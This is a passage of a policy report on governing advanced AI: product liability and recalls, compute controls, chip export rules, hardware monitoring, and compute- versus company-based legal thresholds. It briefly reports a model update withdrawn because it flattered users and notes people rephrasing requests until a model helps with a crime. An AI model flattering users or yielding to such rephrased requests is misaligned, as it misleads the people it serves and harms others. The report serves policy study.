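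The European Commission can take states that miss the deadline to court, but this takes years. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million over its delay with a directive on whistle-blowers, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Until a late state adopts the new law, victims there generally have to rely on the old national law. Even where the new law is in force, it applies only to products that reach the market after the deadline. The old and new rules will operate together for about ten years, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

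### What carries over to general-purpose models

The duty to report defects carries over to AI most easily, and the EU already applies a version of it to software. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in a product. They must also send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, as The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains. These rules concern security, so they would not require a developer to report that its chatbot had given dangerous medical advice, but a legislature could write a similar rule for that.

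Recall can work better for AI than for cars if the developer runs the model on its own machines. Car owners have to bring their vehicles in, and many never do. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for everyone within days, after users complained that the model flattered them. But repairing a model is less certain than replacing a faulty airbag inflator, because retraining it to stop one kind of bad answer may change other answers too.

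A duty to monitor the product after sale also makes sense for a hosted model, because the developer can see how people use it. But the developer may not see the resulting harm. If bad advice hurt a patient, the hospital would notice long before the developer did, so the hospital would have to report it, as drivers and garages report faults in cars.

Crash tests are much harder to copy. A car has a known purpose, and engineers can list most of the ways it might hurt someone. A general-purpose model might be used for anything from writing software to advising patients, so its possible harms are harder to list. Unlike a crash test, an AI test would also have to account for people who deliberately look for weaknesses, such as someone who rephrases a request for help with a crime until one version works. The 1972 airbag ruling suggests a legal difficulty as well. If a court could reject a safety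 standard because the test dummy was not specified precisely enough, a developer could object to an AI test whose result changed with the wording of the questions or the time the model had to reason.

A car's design also stays fairly stable after the car leaves the factory, although this is becoming less true now that Tesla carries out many recalls by sending new software to its cars. A deployer can change an AI model much more, by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software, so a test result may soon be out of date. Car law therefore suits an AI product with one purpose better than the general-purpose model it is built on. The maker of a hiring tool could certify that the tool had passed a set test for bias, and a regulator could buy a copy and check, but nobody could write a comparable test for everything a general-purpose model might do.

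### Those who deny that AI is a product

Andrew Ng would regulate the uses of AI and not the models. He compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and he thinks it makes sense to regulate those products and not the motor. *How should AI be regulated?* also argues for regulating uses. It adds that drug trials are a poor example to follow, because the effects of AI are too diffuse for a trial to measure, and argues instead for technical standards that companies and other affected groups negotiate with help from the government.

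Ng's comparison works when the danger comes from what somebody builds with the motor, but not when the motor itself is defective. Takata's airbag inflators were only a component, but they were dangerous in every car that contained them. How well the comparison fits AI depends on how many of the dangers come from what people build with a model and how many come from flaws in the model itself. A model that invents medical facts will probably do so in many applications, so its developer may be the only company that can fix the problem properly. The Law Commission of England and Wales is now asking whether AI models, as well as the systems built on them, should count as products, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026).

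Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, rejects applying product law to AI. He argues that product law counts harms without weighing them against benefits, so a company that has helped a million people gets no credit for that when one person sues. Like Curl and Rozenshtein, he points out that a model's useful and dangerous abilities are often the same. He also thinks that autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) will act in ways that neither their developers nor their users could have predicted. In those cases, he argues, liability cannot make anyone more careful and may stop companies from releasing agents.

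His point about benefits is too sweeping. The Food and Drug Administration approves cancer drugs with severe side effects because the patients would otherwise die, and American courts often weigh a design's usefulness against its risks before they call it defective. His point about autonomy is stronger. But a developer that cannot predict what its agent will do can still limit what the agent can access, and strict liability would give it a reason to do so.

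Leicht is more convincing about harms that no single product causes. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, no safety test of one phone or one app would have revealed it, because the damage came from all of them together. AI companions could have a similar effect. He also points out that product rules usually apply only once a company sells something. An unsold car rarely hurts the public, but an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The EU directive also covers products that a company puts into service without selling them, which might allow some claims for harm done before a sale.

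Leicht would instead regulate the inputs to AI, including the companies that build it and whoever controls the data, computing power and models. He accepts that some preventable scams, crimes and job losses would still happen. Regulating inputs would at least let a government act before there was a product to test.

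## How much can be controlled through chips and data centres?

Of the inputs that Leicht would regulate, computing power is the one that governments already restrict. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons why it is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Officials can detect it, withhold it and count it, and very few companies can supply it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues rate compute against the alternatives as follows, though the ratings are their own judgments and not measurements:

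| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Easy to count | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | High |

### Do the four properties hold up?

Frontier training is easy to detect because it needs so much equipment. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is about as much as 20,000 American homes use. Only around 140 data centres worldwide were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023.

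Officials who have located a data centre still do not know what runs inside it, because climate simulations and financial models also use a lot of power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to fool it. Even that accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 40 are AI training, and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It would flag 38 of the 40 training runs but also 48 of the other jobs, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

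Chips are also easy to withhold. Two customers cannot use the same computing capacity at the same time, and whoever has the chip can cut off everyone else's access. An algorithm, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Once a chip is sold, however, the buyer controls access to it, and a government that regrets the export cannot switch it off.

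Withholding chips is less effective once a dangerous model exists. Training takes thousands of chips, but running one copy of the finished model may take only a few dozen, so thieves could run it with little chance of being noticed. They could not offer it to millions of users, because that also takes thousands of chips.

Chips are easy to count, and their makers publish their speeds, but it is harder to say what a given amount of compute can do. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, mainly because developers bought more chips, and this has kept the most advanced projects large and visible. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any particular ability. Suppose the requirement for some dangerous ability halves every year. A developer who needs 20,000 chips today would need 2,500 in three years and about 600 in five. A control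 on large clusters would delay that developer for only a few years, although it would still affect the newest abilities. Some specialised models need little compute from the start, and Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute would miss them.

The supply chain is most concentrated at the machines that make the chips:

- **ASML** is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.
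- **TSMC** had about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest.
- **Nvidia** had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the usual kind of AI chip, according to estimates from 2021 to 2023.

ASML's position is probably the safest, because EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia's is weaker than its share suggests. That share leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Nvidia also has a rival in AMD, and by May 2026 the United States had approved both companies to sell about the same number of chips to the Chinese company ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. A government that controlled only Nvidia's chips would miss a growing part of the market, but nearly all these designers still need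 TSMC to make their chips.

### Licences, customer checks and location checks

The US Commerce Department requires a licence to export chips above set performance levels to certain destinations. For each shipment, the exporter names the buyer, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. They can also put a company on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. Ansari points out that the system relies on officials being able to check who uses the chips after the sale, but does not itself give them a way to do so.

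Know-your-customer rules cover that later period. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari describes a proposal for them to add up each customer's hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. However, each provider sees only its own customers, and a developer that owns its chips has no provider to check it.

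These checks also depend on companies that earn money from the customers they check. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer when it came under suspicion of supplying restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026.

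In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Representative Brian Mast, who questioned Nvidia's top lawyer in private, said the company probably had only the controls of a video-game chip maker.

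Under a reporting rule, a company that owns a large cluster of chips tells the government the cluster's location and computing power. A chip registry would go further by recording who owns each chip from the time it is made until it is destroyed. Either would help officials decide whom to inspect by showing which companies could train a large model, but neither would show what a company was training. Sastry and colleagues warn that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a registry.

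A location check works out roughly where a chip is from the time it takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is:

300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

If a chip answers a server in Singapore quickly enough, it cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 km away. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because an ordinary network delay could explain it. The researchers Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari cites, estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

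An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, however, Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Tracking would help against smuggling but not against renting, because a company in China can use a chip over the internet while the chip stays in the Malaysian data centre listed in its papers.

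### Monitoring built into the chip

Some researchers want chips to record or limit their own use, so that officials need not rely on the owner. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, including the older ones, and judged how close each is to working:

| Readiness | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Workable now | Cloud usage records, power readings, customs data, inspections of data centres, cutting off cloud customers, export controls |
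| Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks, location checks by software, chip registries |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training that starts only if several parties approve it, limits inside chips on how many can work together |

Nearly everything workable now is paperwork, inspection or data that companies already collect. The functions built into the chip itself mostly need research.

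The simplest of these is a counter that adds up a chip's operations, so that a regulator need not rely on a developer's own figure for training compute. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to prevent an owner from changing the total. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent way to verify the figures that developers report.

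A proof of training would show how a developer produced a model. The developer would save copies of the weights at intervals and record the data used between them. An inspector could later rerun a few of these intervals and check whether each saved copy led to the next. Nobody has yet made the procedure both secure and efficient enough for large models.

A chip with an off-switch would need a new digital licence from time to time and would slow down or stop without one. Governments would then keep the power over chips that they now lose when the chips are sold. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down computers in other countries, and Ansari expects many states to refuse chips on those terms. Some designers suggest requiring several governments to agree before a chip stops, though no one has worked out in detail how that would work.

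Ansari thinks a chip that could be broken into might still be good enough for a treaty if it kept evidence of the tampering. Nuclear inspectors rely on similar evidence from seals that show when someone has interfered with them.

The greater difficulty is how long this would take. Ansari cites an estimate that developing these functions would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would be another 4 years before enough chips had them. If work had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and 2034. By then, China or others might be making enough advanced chips without the functions, and the few companies that dominate today could no longer impose them on everyone.

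### The American export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences to sell advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment to make them, to China. Nvidia then designed slower versions for China that fell outside the limits, and the department tightened the limits a year later.

The Biden administration went much further in January 2025 with its AI diffusion rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and also covered the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

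In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 percent fee for the US government. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the publication of the licence records on 19 November 2026. Chip companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December and May, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Of those, 272,000 (31 percent) could go to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, although the Pentagon lists all four as linked to China's military.

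Very few of these chips reached China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that a Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were tiny. Nvidia says that its licences came with strict conditions and that it has since stopped the shipments. The records therefore show how far American policy moved rather than how much computing power China gained.

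The interim rule of 16 November 2026 concerns renting. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department now treats remote use of a restricted chip much like a shipment of the chip itself. An exporter needs a licence if it has reason to know that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to:

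12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is a small fraction of a frontier cluster. If each chip managed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 760 of them would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The rule counts linked data centres together, so Chinese customers cannot stay below the limit just by putting the chips in different buildings.

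Like the exporter, a data centre that later starts to serve such customers needs its own licence, and one that already served them has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Commercial systems that only recommend things, such as products or videos, are exempt. Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence too, because Commerce sees a risk that chips will be sent on from there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for buyers with American headquarters.

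None of this is a ban, since officials will decide each application on its merits, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out. The effect therefore depends on who is deciding, and the same department approved the H200 sales under a similar standard.

Congress is trying to reduce that discretion. Senators of both parties questioned Huang about smuggling on 3 December 2026, as Hendrix (2026) records in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. US officials suspect a former Megaspeed executive who had a relationship with Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include three measures in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports:

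- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking exported AI chips or checking stocks of them.
- The Match Act would restrict more of the equipment that ASML, Tokyo Electron and others sell to China. The United States would negotiate with its allies first, and then apply the limits to foreign companies itself.

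Congress had not yet passed the defence bill in early December, though it has passed one every year for half a century. An earlier version of the Overwatch Act would have given Congress 30 days to block individual licences, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The House has separately passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license the renting of computing power without having to tie the rule to a shipment of chips.

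### Do the controls slow China down?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. The range is wide because the estimate relies on scattered public evidence of a hidden trade. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now says he believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

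The US Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips in about six months, more than six times the middle estimate of the number smuggled in a year. If all of them had shipped, the change in US policy would have weakened the controls much more than smuggling did.

The evidence that the controls have made chips scarce in China is stronger than the evidence that they have held back Chinese models. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The applications for 3.4 million chips also suggest that Chinese companies could not get enough good chips at home, though sellers may have asked for more than they expected to deliver. But Ansari cites a study that finds Chinese models performing competitively within months of leading American releases. The short gap might mean that the controls have failed or that Chinese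 developers would otherwise be ahead, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

Opponents argue that the controls create the rivals they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from a Chinese chip maker, which can spend the money on developing better chips. Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. But a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues, which Ansari summarises, supports part of the argument. In their model, very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation, while the rival can get round very loose ones, so the best policy lies in between.

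Supporters can answer that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. Estimates of its progress differ widely. One study Ansari cites puts China generations behind in areas such as EUV lithography, while another finds that some Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs.

A ban on chip sales to China gives Chinese manufacturers more customers, but a ban on advanced lithography machines limits how many good chips they can make, however many customers they have. The case for chip controls is therefore much stronger if the equipment controls hold, and the equipment controls could still be tightened. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year, though it is not allowed to sell its most advanced machines there. The version of the Match Act that negotiators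 accepted would let toolmakers service restricted machines in China with American permission, while an earlier version would have banned such servicing.

Export controls on chips do not require anyone to make AI safer. A Chinese customer with a licence does not have to test its models, and an American developer can buy as many chips as it can afford. The controls determine who has computing power, which matters for military competition and perhaps for a hostile state's ability to attack a power grid, but they do not reduce the risk of an accident at an American laboratory.

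### Power connections and building permits

Local officials can limit domestic computing power without an AI law. A large data centre needs land, planning permission and a grid connection, and refusing any of these can stop it. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin after 2021 because electricity was short. Texas imposed a pause in August 2026, and local ballot measures on data centres followed in November. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

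Most of these limits come from worries about electricity bills, water and noise, and they are a very imprecise way to make AI safer. A county that refuses a permit cannot tell whether the data centre would have trained a frontier model or stored ordinary files. The company can usually build somewhere else, perhaps where the rules are weaker. If enough places refused, computing power would grow more slowly for everyone, including hospitals and universities. Frontier developers might be affected least, because they can pay more than anyone else for the remaining capacity.

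Federal law has now moved in the other direction. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed an act that speeds up approval of energy and infrastructure projects, limits who can sue over them and makes it harder for courts to block construction. New data centres will have to plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. Rich developers can afford to do this, so the requirement will probably change who pays for the power more than how much computing they build.

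An AI regulator could still use permits to collect information. The operator of a large new data centre already has to tell the utility how much power it wants and when. Before the operator connects the building, a state could also require it to report how many AI chips the building will hold and who will rent them. That would give officials much of the information they would get from a cluster-reporting rule, at a time when the operator has a strong reason to answer.

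## Should a rule be triggered by the model or by the company?

Most laws on advanced AI apply only when a developer trains a single model using more than a set number of operations, called the compute threshold. Critics would rather base the rules on the size of the company. For now, both methods pick out nearly the same developers, but they could pick out different ones as training methods change.

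### Where the thresholds came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the government on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which is fast enough to reach 10^26 in about 12 days. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the reporting threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, presumably because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. The Commerce Department was due to replace these figures with its own, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

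California's SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Critics objected that as computing got cheaper, the bill would come to cover ordinary models, so legislators also required the training compute to cost more than $100 million. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

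The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can dispute this. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities are comparable. Caputo thinks the threshold will matter more in practice than this flexibility suggests, because the Commission's AI Office cannot evaluate every general-purpose model and needs some way to decide which ones to look at.

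None of these thresholds marks a point at which models are known to become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan say no research had shown that models trained with more than 10^26 operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047 accepted that its threshold was a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4. The EU's lower threshold covered GPT-4 too.

### How to estimate a model's training compute

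For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. It then needs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

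6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

A training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations is more than three times the EU threshold but only 36 percent of the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, used almost exactly this much computing power, so it could count as a systemic risk under EU law and fall outside California's SB 1047.

If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need 104 days to train this model. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $50 million. At the same rent, a model that took slightly more than 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million to train, so SB 1047 would have covered it. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, the same model would cost $70 million and fall outside the bill, though it would be just as capable.

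### The case for counting operations

Toner and Fist found compute attractive as a trigger because, for a given type of model, more training compute usually means greater abilities. New abilities are therefore likely to appear first in the models that take the most compute to train. Checking whether the law applies also takes little work, because developers and cloud companies already keep the necessary records.

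A developer knows roughly how much computing power training will take before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. Duties can therefore begin before there is a model to test, which matters if the danger may arise inside the laboratory, during training or internal use. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls fairly steadily as computing power and data increase. Caputo notes that this lets officials roughly predict how large an advance a planned model will be, though some abilities have come as a surprise.

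A high computing threshold exempts small companies without a separate rule. A start-up that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning somebody else's model will never come near 10^26 operations of its own.

### What the count leaves out

In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, was much smaller than the leading models but did better than many of them at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Google, DeepSeek and others soon adopted the same approach.

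In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, but even a much smaller reduction could take a model below a threshold. Ansari finds that neither the EU Act nor the 2023 order attached any duty to inference compute.

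Adding inference compute to the total would not solve the problem. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses:

2 × 100 billion × 50,000 = 10^16 operations

The model would have to run ten billion times to reach 10^26 operations. A popular homework assistant might reach that total because it has so many customers, but a model with the same abilities that one criminal ran a thousand times would not.

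The later stages of training cause a smaller problem. Developers first train a model to predict text, which takes most of the compute, and then improve it in post-training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that post-training once took about 1 percent of the compute and that by mid-2025 observers put it at 10 to 20 percent. If the first stage takes 8.5 × 10^25 operations and post-training makes up 10 percent of the total, the total is 9.4 × 10^25, just below the American line. At 20 percent, the total is 1.06 × 10^26, just above it.

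Legislators can deal with this by counting both stages, as California's SB 53 does. But reinforcement learning may add more ability per operation than the first stage, which would let a developer improve a model a great deal while hardly changing the total number of operations.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer has a large model answer many questions, then trains a small model to imitate the answers. By the formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, a fiftieth of the total for the 400-billion-parameter model, yet the small model may inherit many of the larger one's skills. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. To apply that test, inspectors would have had to determine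 where a model's training data came from.

Even with honest developers, people can disagree about which operations to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several open questions:

- Should the total include the compute that another model used to write artificial training data? The European Commission's guidelines of 2025 generally include it.
- If training fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, do the lost operations count?
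- If a model keeps learning after its release, does all its later use count as training?
- If a covered model helps to design a more efficient successor, should the law cover the successor too, even though it took less compute?

Toner and Fist accept that a legislature could answer all of these questions. But two states might answer differently, so that only one covered a given model. Each answer also gives developers a way to stay just under the threshold. They compare this with an American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led people to split large payments into smaller ones. A regulator that suspected developers of doing the same would have to audit their training records, and the threshold would no longer be cheap to enforce.

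### How efficiency erodes a fixed threshold

The better algorithms that weaken controls on chips also erode a fixed threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today. The table shows how many it would take later if the requirement fell to a third, or to a sixth, every year:

| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
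| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years, a developer could build a model with this ability without reaching even the EU's threshold. The computing power needed to train it would fall below that threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster rate.

The rate is very uncertain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, several of them at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months since 2012, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, a requirement of 10^26 would fall to about 7 × 10^23 at the fastest rate in that range, but only to 1.7 × 10^25 at the slowest, which is still above the EU line. A later study by Ho and others, based on benchmark scores, found somewhat faster progress.

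But a group led by Hans Gundlach at MIT argued in 2025 that most of the measured gain came from a design change that helps large models far more than small ones. If so, developers with few chips have gained much less than the average, and dangerous abilities may take longer to reach them.

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and many of the models they train will be well behind the frontier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would address this problem by letting the Commerce Department raise the bill's thresholds by regulation. It would not address the erosion, because the department could not lower the thresholds. The department would have to take advances in efficiency into account, but these are mainly a reason to lower a threshold, because a dangerous ability then takes less compute.

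The erosion matters less if the threshold is meant to give early warning. If new abilities do appear first in the most expensive models, even a fixed threshold will cover the first model that can help with a biological weapon. At the slower rate in the table, the government would have about two years before developers could build such a model with a tenth of the compute. It could use that time to work on vaccines or protect power grids. But the threshold would not stop the later models, and it gives no warning of an ability that comes from a new method at low cost.

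### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan favor entity-based regulation, which would cover companies that spend heavily on AI research. They argue that because experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, the main purpose of regulation, for now, should be to help the government and the public find out. They conclude that the law should apply to the companies at the frontier, which will see most of the evidence first. This is a convincing reason for disclosure rules, but a weaker one for rules meant to stop a known danger, which could come from a company well behind the frontier.

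Another premise of the case for company-based rules is that many risks come from the company as a whole. A developer might protect a powerful training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two of its models might be dangerous only in combination, for example a capable agent without secret biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. A rule that covered each model separately could miss all of these risks.

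Such cases are a reason for the duties to cover the whole company, but not for money to be the trigger. A law could apply to every company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, and then regulate the company's security, staff checks and internal use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss this hybrid themselves and say it would bring many of the same benefits.

They also compare AI with finance and medicine. Once a drug has left the factory, nothing its maker does is likely to make it more dangerous, so regulators approve each drug. A bank's mistakes can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI company that runs its model for millions of customers is more like the bank, because it has to keep watching for new attacks and can change the model at any time. The comparison with banks fits open-weight models much less well,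 because what a developer does after publishing the weights has little effect on how other people use them.

The most important premise for choosing a trigger is that companies change more slowly than models. Training methods may be different in two years, but the list of companies at the frontier will probably be much the same, and a legislator without technical training can follow it in the business news. This seems right, but a spending threshold also goes out of date. If research spending keeps growing, a threshold of $1 billion a year will eventually cover companies far from the frontier.

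Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models would count, meaning models intended to reason about as well as a typical person or better. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they say a legislature could choose another or count only spending on compute. They present the proposal as exploratory.

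In a separate draft statute, Ball used a different measure of size, an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States over a year. This measure would suit harms that grow with a product's popularity, such as bad medical advice. It would not cover a model that a company used only internally, or one that had few customers but could help somebody build a weapon.

### Three difficult companies

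A cheap but capable newcomer is hard for either kind of trigger. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training DeepSeek's V3 took a third of the computing power set as the EU threshold and about 3 percent of the American one, although V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many tests. DeepSeek put the cost of the chips for training at less than $6 million, excluding its earlier research and experiments. A trigger of $1 billion in yearly spending would probably also miss a company that worked so cheaply. Of the triggers in these laws, only the European Commission's power to designate a model could have covered V3, and only if officials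 had noticed it in time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, entity-based rules would still be necessary but might not be enough, and that they have no very good answer for what those rules would miss. They mainly recommend protecting critical infrastructure against attack. They also mention strict limits on owning powerful models, but worry that these would restrict personal liberty and doubt that they would work without close international cooperation.

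A revenue test can also miss a new developer that has plenty of money but no customers. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, relied on revenue to decide which developers to cover. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. The FRONTIER Act would close only part of the loophole. Such a company would have some duties as soon as it crossed the compute threshold, but the bill's heavier duties apply only to a company that has both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not be subject to them.

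The second difficult case is a company that splits itself up. Suppose a developer that spends $1.5 billion a year divides its work among three subsidiaries that spend $500 million each. If the law counted each subsidiary's spending separately, it would cover none of them. Courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. A regulator would also easily notice such a split, because so few companies work at the frontier. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add up the money of a developer and its affiliates.

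The FRONTIER Act defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that could leave out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A rule based on common control would also miss a large company that pays an independent start-up to do its research but takes no controlling share.

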